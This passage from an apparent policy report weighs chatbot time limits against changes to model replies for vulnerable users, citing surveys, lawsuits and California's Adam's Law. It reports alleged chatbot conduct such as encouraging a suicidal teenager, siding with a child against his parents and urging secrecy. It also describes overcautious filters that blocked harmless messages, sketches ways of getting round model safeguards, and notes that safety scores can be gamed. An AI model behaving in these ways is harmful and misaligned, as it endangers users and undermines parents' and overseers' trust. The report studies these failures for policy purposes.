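The second dispute began when OpenAI made its model less agreeable. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, and users complained that its replies were colder. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back, according to press reports that Kirgis and colleagues cite. In September, GPT-4o's users objected again when ChatGPT began sending some of their sensitive conversations to other models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged the "strong reactions" in a statement that Willison reproduced. He said that ChatGPT switched models one message at a time and would tell users which model was active if they asked.

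OpenAI retired GPT-4o in early 2026. The blog Codependent AI describes an influx of GPT-4o users to Claude that February, bringing their AI companions with them. It gives no numbers, but if many people moved, changing a model can cause displacement just as a time limit can. This displacement might be better, since Claude did much better than GPT-4o in Lee's conversation, though users who moved to Grok would have fared worse.

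### Better replies and users' health

Almost all of these figures measure the quality of replies, and few measure what happened to people afterwards. A 65% fall in poor replies doesn't necessarily mean 65% less harm, because some poor replies do far more harm than others.

In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the simulated user eventually accepted ChatGPT's advice to call a crisis line. The user kept typing while claiming to be in an ambulance and then at the hospital, and ChatGPT kept responding encouragingly. Referring the user to help counts as good behaviour, but the test can't show whether a real person would have called.

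An Anthropic study from June 2025 came slightly closer to measuring users' well-being. It found that people who talked to Claude about emotional issues tended to become more positive during the conversation, according to Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025). This is encouraging, but people may also sound happier after a chatbot confirms their delusions.

OpenAI offered outside researchers up to $2 million for work on AI and mental health, and received more than 1,000 applications. In August 2026 Anthropic announced $5 million for independent tests of how models affect their users. In its guidance, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic asks researchers to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful replies, test the product people actually use, and disclose how simulated users differ from real ones.

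Break reminders don't change the model's replies, so their effect must be measured differently. In its October 2025 results, OpenAI lists them among the improvements to ChatGPT but gives no separate figure for their effect. The company could measure it by withholding the reminder from a random group of users and comparing how soon each group stopped, how quickly they came back and how much they chatted over the following month.

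## What users, families and court filings report

Companies can score a chatbot's replies, but they rarely learn what happened to the people who read them. Users and families can describe what happened, sometimes over several months, and in what order. The order helps show when a safety measure could have taken effect.

### Frequent use and long sessions

From June to August 2025, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week (*Always Want to Use it for Everything*, 2026). The researchers compared the 74 who agreed somewhat or strongly that they were dependent on chatbots with the other 216.

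Four of the questions were about time, with answers on seven-point scales. In the table, a correlation of 0 means no link with feeling dependent and 1 means a perfect link:

| Question | Correlation | Median answer, dependent group | Median answer, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often they use chatbots | 0.53 | 5 (several times a day) | 3 (several times a week) |
| How their use has changed | 0.35 | 5 (increased a lot) | 4 (increased a little) |
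| How long ago they started | 0.21 | 4 | 4 |
| How long a session lasts | 0.17 | 2 | 2 |

The researchers used a strict test that counted only differences between the groups of at least 0.7 standard deviations. Only frequency and growth passed. Session length could therefore still have a modest link with dependence, too small to pass the test.

If frequency matters more than session length, rules based on long sessions will miss many of the people who feel dependent. Some American states require companion chatbots to show a notice after three hours of use. Somebody who opens a chatbot twelve times a day for five minutes each time would never see that notice or reach a one-hour session cap or a two-hour daily cap. A tool like one sec, which adds a delay when someone opens an app, would affect this person twelve times a day. Milton and colleagues don't think their findings justify changing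 the law yet, but they suggest lawmakers consider frequency as well as session length.

The participants mostly described dependence as handing over work and decisions. One let a chatbot do entire assignments and barely read the questions. Another felt a need to consult a chatbot before making a decision, and a programmer had noticed their coding skills fading as they spent more time reviewing code than writing it. A time limit would do little to reduce this kind of dependence, because a chatbot can do an assignment in seconds. A chatbot that asked questions or commented on the user's draft, like those in Chen and Gero's experiment, could help from the first message.

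Flattery may also play a part. The researchers asked about 15 chatbot features, and only the chatbot's validation of the user's thoughts and feelings clearly separated the groups. The dependent group typically said this somewhat increased their use, though people don't always know why they use something.

A more basic problem is that the main finding relies on self-reported dependence. Participants often described dependence in terms of frequent use, so someone may call themselves dependent only because they open ChatGPT ten times a day. The correlation would then partly reflect how people define dependence. People can also feel dependent without being harmed. Most of the 74 did not score as dependent on existing questionnaires, and both groups typically gave the lowest possible answer on losing sleep and on failing to cut down.

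The survey is also a weak test of long sessions because few participants seem to have had them. Only five people in the dependent group used chatbots for companionship, such as talking to a favourite character. A rule for people who spend all night with a companion chatbot could still be useful, even if session length reveals little about students who use ChatGPT for coursework. In Fang and colleagues' four-week study, longer daily use did correlate with greater dependence.

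### Teenagers who tried to stop

In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) analysed 318 posts from a Reddit forum about Character.AI. The posts were written between January 2023 and April 2025 by users who appeared to be 13 to 17. At that time, teenagers could still chat freely with the characters.

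Total time was part of the problem for some users. One reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, or nearly 13 hours a day, which a two-hour daily cap would have reduced to 14 hours a week. Others described skipping meals, missing classes or losing sleep to keep chatting. A night-time block could at least have protected their sleep.

Many teenagers had already tried to limit their use. In 60 posts, they were frustrated that they couldn't stop, and in 36 they asked for advice on quitting. Fifteen posts described a relapse. Some teenagers had deleted the app many times and reinstalled it when they felt low. Deleting an app is about the strongest limit a person can set alone, but it is still a soft limit because they can reinstall the app in a minute. A hard limit would have kept them off the app at that moment, but it would not have helped with their low mood.

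In 18 posts, teenagers said they used Character.AI less because of new friends, a relationship or other commitments. In another 17, they had stopped or lost interest because stricter filters made the characters dull or blocked harmless messages, including hugs. Those filters changed the replies, but they also reduced use without a timer. This fits the idea that less engaging replies can act as a soft usage limit, but it doesn't show that the teenagers were better off. In six posts, teenagers described trying similar sites instead.

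None of these figures measures how common such problems are. The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict" and "quit", so they were studying teenagers who were already worried. People who gave up the app easily had little reason to post.

Relapse is also a frequent subject on forums for both adults and teenagers. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) examined two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and one about chatbot addiction. It classified 153 posts as mainly about relapse, recovery and support, and 72 as mainly about ways of coping. One user who had been dependent for about a year wanted to stop after the chatbot produced a disgusting reply. A better model might have spared that person the shock, but they might also have kept using it.

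### Outages and the closure to minors

An outage is an accidental hard limit that shuts everyone out without warning and with no known end. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) describes a user who had a panic attack after waking to find a chatbot site unavailable. Another user built a replacement because they couldn't bear to wait for access to return.

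Changing the model can cause similar distress. One user described a character as dead after an update altered its personality. Users who are attached to a chatbot can therefore experience either measure as a loss, and companies should probably warn them first. But warning people about a limit may make it less effective. In the Norwegian gambling trial, players stayed away longer when they couldn't see when the break would end.

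The paper draws on 3,930 posts that a language model classified as relevant to teenagers. In the posts that discuss age restrictions, users often accepted a ban on sexual content but objected to losing the whole service, which they used for comfort, creativity and getting through hard times. One had relied on an app to manage their mental health and lost access because they were a minor. Another stopped using a platform when it asked to verify their face. The researchers conclude that teenagers can support stronger protection and still find an abrupt, total restriction harmful.

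These reactions help explain how teenagers may have experienced Character.AI's closure of open-ended chat in November 2025, although the posts cover several services. The closure was less abrupt than an outage, but for somebody who wanted comfort, the remaining video and story features were a poor substitute. Other teenagers may have been relieved. In the earlier posts from the Character.AI forum, some had pleaded for help with quitting, and the closure ended the chats they had failed to give up alone.

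*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports anecdotal evidence that young people still get into Character.AI, where signing up with a false age is easy.

### How far a lawsuit can settle the question

Court filings contain details that surveys lack, including dates, times and long passages of conversation with the chatbot. But the plaintiff's lawyers choose which passages to quote in a complaint, and even a full transcript can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

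Two of the cases below, those of Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin, are part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. A judge combined 13 lawsuits against OpenAI in January 2026, as the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported. By August, the court had approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The court does not appear to have set a trial date or ruled on the allegations since then.

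The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to how common the harm is. A family can sue only if it finds the conversations and connects them with what happened, so some harm never reaches a court. Lawsuits also leave out people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide. Not every complaint is an independent account. Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, but *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the complaints share large identical passages.

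Some deaths would also follow chatbot conversations by coincidence. In October 2025, 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. At a suicide rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, which is close to the world average, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. A death after months of conversation is therefore not enough to show that the conversations caused it, though this doesn't excuse a reply that encourages suicide.

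### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a teenager from Orange County, California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of using ChatGPT. California's Adam's Law is named after him. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging wrongful death, negligence and a defective product.

According to the family's *First Amended Complaint*, he told ChatGPT five days before his death that he didn't want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT allegedly replied that this did not mean he owed them survival, and offered to draft a suicide note. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT gave him practical help in his final conversation with it, which was taking place at 4:33 a.m.

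A block from midnight to 6 a.m., like the one Meta has agreed to for teenagers, would have closed ChatGPT before then. Even a few hours' delay can matter, because the most dangerous phase of a suicidal crisis often passes. But the block might have stopped only the last conversation, and he had allegedly received encouragement days earlier. A daily cap would have reduced his use over those months, but an exchange like the one about his parents takes only a minute or two.

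ChatGPT could have helped sooner if, when the teenager wrote about his parents, it had urged him to talk to them, given him a crisis line's number and refused to help with a note. The family alleges that OpenAI had the means to intervene. Their complaint claims that the company used its technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

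OpenAI introduced its break reminder and quiet hours only after his death. Quiet hours would also have required his parents to know they needed to set them.

### Zane Shamblin

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old from Texas, began using ChatGPT for homework help. His family alleges that months of conversations encouraged him to withdraw from other people and made him psychologically dependent on the chatbot, according to a summary of the complaint by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). He died by suicide in mid-2025 after a final conversation that lasted more than four hours.

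That conversation took place in the early morning. According to a CNN report carried by KTVZ, ChatGPT mostly responded with affirmations as he wrote about ending his life, and one reply read "I'm not here to stop you." It first gave him a suicide hotline number after about four and a half hours.

A hard two-hour cap would have ended the conversation long before that, and a night-time block could have prevented it. Either might have spared him hours of harmful replies. But an ordinary lockout screen would also have left him alone without the hotline number. If the screen had shown the number, he would have seen it two and a half hours sooner.

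The larger obstacle is that he was an adult. Meta's upcoming limits and ChatGPT's quiet hours are for teenagers. Adults do get OpenAI's break reminder, but it is easy to dismiss. Few adults would accept a chatbot that locked them out every night. Changing the replies would have protected him at any age, and ChatGPT could have given him the number as soon as he mentioned suicide.

A usage limit might also have left the earlier problem in place. Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing the family, emphasises on its page *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* that GPT-4o could keep track of past conversations. If so, a new session after a break might still have drawn on them.

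### The Texas teenager with screen-time limits

In the third case, the mother of a Texas teenager with autism testified to the United States Senate under her initials. According to *Testimony of A.F* (A.F., 2025), her son downloaded Character.AI in 2023, and within months he was having daily panic attacks, harming himself and withdrawing from his family. She discovered his chatbot conversations when she took his phone to look for an explanation. They had gone on for months despite screen-time limits, parental controls and a ban on social media.

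Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024) reported that when the boy, by then 17, complained about his restricted screen time, a chatbot allegedly expressed sympathy with children who kill their parents. His mother testified that the characters had also blamed his parents and persuaded him not to seek help.

No court has tried these claims. The family sued in December 2024, and A.F. described a dispute over whether the case belonged in private arbitration under a contract that capped the company's liability at $100. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle this and several other cases without admitting liability, according to Fortune (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported that the terms were secret and that judges still had to approve them. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy nine months later.

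The case doesn't prove that screen-time limits are useless. It is unclear from the testimony how long the boy could use his phone or whether he got around the limits, and without them he might have spent even more time with the characters. A stricter cap would have reduced his exposure further, but it might also have given him more to complain about to a chatbot that allegedly took his side against his parents.

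A better reply would have mattered most here, because it could have made the limit easier to accept. The chatbot could have acknowledged his anger, rejected violence and suggested that he talk to his parents about the rules. A company's default limit for all teenagers might cause less conflict at home than one that parents impose. But if parents can lift it, as they can under Meta's agreement, a teenager who wants more time will still have reason to argue with them.

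## How people and companies get around each measure

A teenager who wants more time than a usage limit allows can argue with a parent or look for a way around it. Most ways around a usage limit involve a different account or product. People can often get around a model's safeguards in the same conversation by changing what they type. Companies can also weaken their own measures, sometimes by failing to apply them.

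### Getting around a usage limit

Users hardly need to evade a soft limit because they can ignore it. They can close a break reminder with one tap, and even the improved pop-up for online slot players got fewer than 2% of them to stop. Many people never switch on an optional limit. Heirene and Wohl (2025) put the usual uptake of voluntary gambling tools at 1% to 17% of players. They object to calling this uptake low without saying what level would be right. That objection is fair, since many customers gamble too little to need a limit.

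To get past a hard limit, a user needs another account, a false age, an adult's help or another product. Some of the best figures on how often children do this come from Australia, which since December 2025 has required large social media companies to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from having accounts. Time limits for minors rely on the same age checks as this account ban, so children can evade them in similar ways.

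eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares surveys of 803 children aged 10 to 15 from just before the ban and about three months after it began. The share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. About seven in ten of those who had an account before the ban still had one. The share who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, and some of these children were using platforms without logging in.

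The 357 children who had an account after three months gave these reasons, and could choose more than one:

| Reason for still having an account | Share |
|---|---|
| A company had not yet asked them to confirm their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed their age as 16 or above | 37.1% |
| An age check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| They got past the check another way, such as with someone else's ID | 12.0% |
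| A parent helped them | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing the old one | 8.5% |
| They used a VPN, which can hide a user's location | 7.4% |

The most common reason involved no evasion by the child. Workarounds would probably become more common if companies checked everyone, so the low figures for VPNs and new accounts don't show that these methods are difficult. Companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*, but the survey shows that the number of removed accounts is a poor measure of how many children stayed away.

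Children could get around China's playtime rules by using a parent's or rented adult account, and the playing records could not show how many did.

### How often age checks are wrong

A company can check a user's age with a document, estimate it from their face, or infer it from how they use the product. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) rates the assurance from documents as high, from faces as low to medium, and from behaviour as low. In 2024 tests by the American standards agency NIST, even the best face-estimation programs misjudged teenagers' ages by about three to five years on average. No program placed more than 35% of 13-year-olds within a year of their true age.

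Age-estimation programs have improved since then. NIST's "Challenge 25" test measures whether software flags people of about 17 for a further check (Biometric Update, *Regula tops NIST facial age estimation benchmark in first appearance*). In May 2024, the false positive rate, meaning the share of young people judged to be 25 or older, ranged from 4.7% to 35.3% for application photos (Biometric Update, *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST ACCS*). By May 2026, the best program's rate was 1.7% (Biometric Update, *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*).

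Face scans seem to have worked far less well on Australian children. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) describes a commercial survey in which 31% of children had had a face scan, and close to half of those said they had passed as over 16. Children may exaggerate, and some will have tried to fool the camera. But the age threshold also matters. A 17-year-old must look eight years older to pass Challenge 25, while a 15-year-old on Instagram needs to look only one year older, so a three-year overestimate would let the 15-year-old through but not the 17-year-old.

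A chatbot company could copy the wider gap and treat everyone who looks under 25 as a child until they show a document. This would catch nearly all 17-year-olds, but it would also make most adults in their early twenties prove their age, and many would refuse. In a British poll cited in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, only 37% of people were willing to show proof of age for social media. Teenagers may also lack a document.

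ChatGPT estimates a user's age from how they use it. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the prediction can change over time, so an account can move into the teenage version after months in the adult one. An adult placed there by mistake can verify their age to get out. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* found no clear data on how well such inference works, but considers it hard to evade because it draws on an account's whole history. But a teenager who opens a new account with a false birth date may go unnoticed for a while, because that account has no history.

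Both measures can fail if the software gets a user's age wrong. A 14-year-old mistaken for an adult gets neither the time limits nor the more cautious replies meant for teenagers.

### Where people go when a product shuts them out

Displacement is use that moves to another account, product or time of day when one is restricted. Among gamblers it seems common enough to matter but far from universal. In the Norwegian survey of Norsk Tipping customers, 752 people had reached a loss limit they had chosen themselves. Of these, 74% of the low-risk gamblers and 71% of the high-risk ones said they had waited until the limit reset, while 6% of the low-risk group and 16% of the high-risk group said they had turned to other companies. Fewer than one in ten of the customers contacted answered the survey, so the true figures could be quite different.

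The German survey also suggests that heavier gamblers are more likely to keep gambling after reaching the deposit limit. Auer and Griffiths found that people who said they had done so had bet and deposited significantly more in the previous month than those who said they had stopped.

Norway banned slot machines in 2007. More people then gambled in bingo halls and on foreign websites, but *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* found that these increases were much smaller than the fall in slot-machine play. When Norway introduced regulated online games in 2014, overall participation in such games rose, while use of foreign sites stayed stable. A regulated alternative may therefore keep people away from riskier products, though it can also attract new customers.

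In Australia, the share of children using messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3% after the social media ban, and online gaming rose slightly. eSafety found no significant change in how often children used chatbots. This is weak evidence that children don't switch to chatbots when social media is banned, because these children reported using social media as often as before and so had little extra time to fill.

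For chatbots, the evidence of users switching to other services comes mainly from people who profit when they do. After Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors, teenagers asked for alternatives on Reddit, and small developers went there to recruit them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) quotes Dennis Colley, who launched the companion site HereHaven in January 2026 and said its core users were about 16 to 25. Asked about trying to attract people leaving Character.AI, Colley said, "You'd be stupid not to". Minh Luong, who built the platform OpenCharacter, said it gained its first 10,000 users through a few Reddit comments and some paid TikTok influencers.

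These accounts show that some users moved, but not what share of Character.AI's teenagers did. Developers also have a reason to exaggerate their success. Still, switching chatbots is probably easier than switching casinos, since many small companion sites require only a ticked box as proof of age.

People who switch to another chatbot site to avoid a limit can end up on one that is less safe and less private. On such sites, the Bureau found popular characters built around incest, coercion and self-harm, including one looking for a "perfect suicide partner". Noé Campo, who runs a small site called Seewa AI, could read every user's conversations even though the site promised that they were encrypted. A teenager who leaves a large company's chatbot because of a two-hour cap could end up less safe than if there had been no cap.

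A few people run a model on their own computer, where no company can enforce a timer or an age check. Cristina López G, a researcher, told the Bureau that some users had formed communities where they teach each other to build chatbots without safeguards. Running a model takes more effort than opening another website, so it is likely to remain uncommon among teenagers.

One remedy for displacement is a single limit across all the services a person uses. Germany's deposit limit applies across licensed operators, whereas Belgium's €200 weekly limit applies to each website separately, as *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* notes. A Belgian with accounts on five sites can therefore deposit €1,000 a week. A shared limit for chatbots would require companies to pool records of who talks to which chatbot and for how long, and many users would find that more intrusive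 than the limit.

A setting on the device would need less data. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) proposes that parents mark a phone or computer once as belonging to a child. The device would then signal this to apps and websites. Ambrose opposes compulsory time limits and age checks for all users, and wants the signal to be used to block age-restricted content. The same signal could switch on a time limit or a more cautious model. It would fail if a child borrowed an unmarked device or used a small foreign site that ignored the signal.

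### Getting around a model's safeguards

Users can present a dangerous request as fiction. They can keep pressing through a long conversation, which made all three models that Salmani and Lewis tested much less safe. They can also write custom instructions that shape the replies in every new chat, or choose an older or less guarded model. Luong's platform let users bring their own models, including some that would "pretty much say anything".

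Tests of these methods mostly measure how often they work on a model, not how often ordinary users try them. Some safeguards also fail when nobody is trying to evade them. Namvarpour and colleagues describe a user who told a chatbot during a role-play that they were underage and expected it to change course. The chatbot kept using sexual language and describing unwanted physical contact with the user's character.

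When people manipulate a chatbot, the company has evidence in the conversation and can retrain the model for everyone. It has no such record when a teenager reaches the daily usage cap and goes elsewhere. But retraining doesn't change copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and stricter replies can drive users away, as Character.AI's filters did.

### How companies weaken their own measures

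A company can technically comply with a session cap by restarting the timer with each new chat. If the cap is one hour, someone who opens a new chat every 55 minutes could talk all night without reaching it. ChatGPT's reminder for teenagers is harder to avoid this way because it adds up use over three hours.

Limits can also be too easy to lift. For example, when gamblers reached their limit, Paf sent them a link for changing it. Any increase took effect only after a week, so people at least couldn't deposit more when they most wanted to.

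Other companies send messages that draw people back. If a Seewa AI user hasn't replied for several days, an automated system emails them about their last conversation. Campo's example was "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" Character.AI had new characters email users to get them to explore more of its library, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*. A cap limits how long people stay once they return, but it doesn't stop these emails, which could arrive during a cooldown or a week that somebody had decided to spend away from the app.

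A company can get around measures that target model behaviour by training its model to pass safety tests. Training on the test conversations, or on close copies, can raise the model's score without making it safer in conversations that the test leaves out. None of the tests described so far shows that a company did this deliberately. A good score can mislead even when nobody is cheating, as the scores from OpenAI's automated tests probably did.

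Testing the finished product can expose failures that a model's score would not show. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes tests by Common Sense Media on accounts linked to a parent. A tester posing as a 13-year-old talked for 15 minutes about harming herself, and ChatGPT sent the parent no alert. It also sent no alert after conversations of up to an hour about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder. A parent who relies on alerts may see no reason to check what else the child is doing, and so may miss evasion.

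### How each measure can undermine or protect the other

A chatbot that pleads with users to stay can undo a break reminder. It could do more damage by encouraging a child to hide their use, because parents enforce many limits. Some parents have told American attorneys general that chatbots encouraged secrecy, although nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

Restrictions can lead to secrecy even when no chatbot encourages it. Among Australian parents whose children had used social media in the past four weeks, the share who did not know about it rose from 23.3% before the country's social media ban to 33.3% after it. eSafety suggests that some children may have become less willing to tell their parents, and that other parents may have assumed the ban worked. In either case, a child who gets into trouble online may find it harder to ask for help.

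A usage limit can also cancel the benefit of a model's good replies by sending users to a chatbot with worse ones. This is most likely when the limit is strict and the company offers nothing else that people want. Allowing short conversations with a carefully trained model might keep more teenagers away from sites without safeguards than closing chat entirely, though no trial has compared the two.

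Each measure can also make the other harder to get around. A cap on the length of a chat gives users less opportunity to wear down the model's safeguards, and users may accept a limit more easily if the model explains why it exists. The model can also help correct a false age by detecting signs that a user who claims to be an adult may be a minor, such as mentions of homework and a curfew.

### Whether a leaky measure can still help most people

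A measure can help most users and still leave much of the harm in place. Suppose that 90 teenagers each use a chatbot for one hour a week after midnight, and another 10 each use it for nine hours, so each group accounts for 90 hours. If a night-time block stops the first group but the 10 heavy users all move their use to another app, the block helps 90% of the teenagers but removes only half of the hours. If the other app does twice as much harm per hour, total harm doesn't fall.

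The result is much better when fewer users move elsewhere. If only two of the ten heavy users do, slightly more than the share of high-risk Norwegian gamblers who went elsewhere, 18 hours remain. Even if each of those hours does twice the harm, total harm falls by 80%. The case for an imperfect limit therefore depends more on how many of the heaviest users get around it, and where they go, than on whether a determined teenager can.

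Partial compliance may also have social benefits. In Australia, the share of children who thought those without social media were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%, even though most children were still using it. Publicity about the ban could explain some of that change. This kind of benefit would matter less for chatbots, which people mostly use alone.

Changing how a chatbot replies affects everyone who doesn't try to get around the change, including people who would never turn on a usage limit. But people who are attached to a chatbot's personality or convinced of a delusion may work hard to get the old replies back, so these changes can also fail for the people most at risk.

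The table compares the main routes. The percentages for Australian children are shares of those who still had an account.

| Route | Who uses it | Effort | Evidence | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissing a reminder | Anyone who sees one | One tap | Fewer than 2% of slot players stopped at a pop-up | A delay and a button for leaving |
| Opening a second account | Users with a limit on one account | Minutes | 8.5% of Australian children opened a new account after losing one | One allowance across accounts |
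| Giving a false age | Children | Seconds | 37.1% of Australian children had an account listing them as 16 or over | Age checks that continue after sign-up |
| Using an adult's account or help | Children | Depends on the adult | 10.9% of Australian children had a parent's help | A child setting on the device |
| Moving to another chatbot | Users attached to companions | Minutes | Small sites recruited Character.AI users; share unknown | The same rules for small companies, and a safe version worth using |
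| Running a model at home | Technically skilled users | High | Reports of online communities | Few options beyond limits on the device |
| Presenting a request as fiction | Role-players and people seeking forbidden answers | Low | Individual accounts | Training that covers role-play |
| Pressing on in a long chat | Persistent users | Many messages | Three open models became much less safe | A cap on chat length, with warning signs carried over |
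| Writing custom instructions | Users who want a fixed personality | Low, once written | One user pasted a personality into chat after chat | Safety rules that users cannot override |
| Choosing a less guarded model | Users who dislike filters | Low to moderate | OpenCharacter let users bring their own | Retiring unsafe models; little effect on downloaded ones |
| Restarting the clock with each chat | Companies | One design choice | A possible loophole, with no documented case here | Counting each person's total time |
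| Making a limit easy to lift | Companies | One design choice | 31% of Paf customers who set a limit at registration later raised or removed it | A waiting period before any increase |
| Sending messages that draw users back | Companies | Low, once automated | Emails from Seewa AI and Character.AI | No such messages during breaks or at night |
| Tuning a model to pass tests | Companies | Moderate | Test scores can mislead; deliberate tuning unproven | Unpublished tests of the finished product |

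## How current laws combine time limits with rules on replies

California has put two of these countermeasures into law. From July 2027, each child's daily time limit must cover all of a company's companion chatbots combined. The company must also take reasonable measures to stop its chatbots from encouraging children to get around parental controls. Both duties come from Adam's Law (Senate Bill 1119), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026).

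### California's first chatbot law

Adam's Law replaces part of SB 243, which the California Legislature passed in 2025. SB 243 requires companies to have a protocol that keeps companion chatbots from producing suicide and self-harm content and refers at-risk users to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, take measures against sexually explicit content, and, at least every three hours, show a notice suggesting a break.

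James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger" in The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. That description fits the law's break reminder, at least, because few of the young adults in Milton and colleagues' survey seem to have had sessions long enough to trigger it, and users can ignore it.

Newsom vetoed a stricter bill the same year. It would have kept companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexually explicit conversations, and Newsom feared that it would amount to a total ban. In January 2026 Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposed a ballot measure. They halted it after child-safety advocates and others criticised its contents and the idea of bypassing the legislature. SB 1119 built on the measure's framework and passed the Senate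 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

### What Adam's Law requires on use

Adam's Law sets four defaults for users under 18. A child can spend up to one hour in a "single continuous usage session" and up to two hours a day chatting with a company's companion chatbots. Push notifications are off, and so is persistent memory, with exceptions for older teenagers.

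Only a parent can change these defaults, and only through an account linked to the child's, so the limits are fixed for a child without a linked parent. In ChatGPT today, unlinking ends a parent's control over quiet hours. Under Adam's Law, unlinking would return a teenager to the default of two hours a day. A teenager whose parent had allowed four hours would lose time, but one whose parent had allowed only 30 minutes would still gain it.

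The session cap is weaker than it looks because the law does not define a continuous session or require a cooldown. A company might let a child start a second hour after a one-minute pause. In the Norwegian gambling trial, most players resumed gambling soon after even a 15-minute break. The two-hour daily cap will therefore probably limit use more than the session cap.

An earlier version of the bill capped a single conversation at an hour. That would have targeted conversation drift directly, but the final wording lets a child continue the same chat in a new session. The memory rules partly make up for this. A company can let 16- and 17-year-olds reopen stored chats if it does not use the chats to build a lasting profile. It can also turn memory on by default for them if it has effective safeguards, such as limits on the number of turns, against the gradual weakening of its safety measures.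 The law has no such exceptions for younger children, so reopening a stored chat might count as persistent memory for them.

Information needed for a child's safety does not count as persistent memory, whatever the child's age. A company could therefore keep something like OpenAI's safety summaries and discard the rest of what the child wrote.

Adam's Law doesn't limit the time of day when children can use a chatbot, so a child can still open one in the middle of the night. An earlier version would have stopped notifications overnight and during school hours, and the final law requires them to be off by default at all hours.

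### What it requires on replies

The law lists 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent with children. Some involve dangerous content, such as encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating. Others involve the chatbot's relationship with the child, such as claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion, simulating romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of the child, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

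The final version covers flattery that is excessive and "disproportionate to the context". The earlier version banned "excessively sycophantic" replies, which it defined partly by whether they served to keep people engaged. The final wording is easier to apply because nobody has to prove why the chatbot praised someone. But it may miss the sycophancy that Batista and Griffiths studied, since a chatbot can choose evidence to suit its user without praising them.

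Several of the rules on replies protect the limits on use. The chatbot should not discourage breaks, suggest that the child needs to return frequently, or encourage the child to hide their use or evade parental controls. Pleading with the child not to leave would clearly conflict with these rules. A hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say, which kept people longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, is harder to classify.

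Companies also need a crisis protocol that refers the child to a suicide hotline or a similar service. If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must help the child connect directly to a helpline, notify a linked parent (when that would not put the child at risk of serious harm), or do both. At this stage the company can help the child reach a helpline without notifying a parent, although Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, describes an alert to parents as compulsory. Once the company knows that the conversations have led a child to serious self-harm, it must notify a parent, if practicable.

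### One teenager's evening

Suppose a 15-year-old without a linked parent uses a general assistant on a school night in autumn 2027. The assistant counts as a companion chatbot, so time spent on homework counts toward the same limit as time spent on companionship.

From 7:00 to 7:50 she gets help with a history essay. From 9:00 to 10:00 she discusses a quarrel with a friend. The chatbot can help her think about the quarrel, but it should not claim to understand her better than her friends do. At 10:00 the session cap stops her. She has used 110 minutes and has ten left.

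She comes back at 11:50 p.m. If the company counts calendar days, she gets another two hours at midnight. If it also lets new sessions start immediately, she can chat until about 2 a.m. with only brief interruptions. She will have spent four hours with the chatbot, two of them after midnight, and the company may have complied with both time limits. The company could prevent this by starting the new day at 6 a.m. or by adding a night-time block like the one Meta has agreed to.

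If a user asks how to get more time, the chatbot should not suggest a second account. But the user can get another two hours on another company's chatbot, because the law does not require companies to apply a shared time limit.

Now suppose she mentions suicide in the last two minutes of a session. The law requires a crisis referral but does not specify whether the session can run past the cap. A company could put the referral on the lockout screen, or let the conversation reach a safe end before the cap takes effect. She has no linked parent, so only the helpline would be available of the two emergency measures.

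### A possible gap in early 2027

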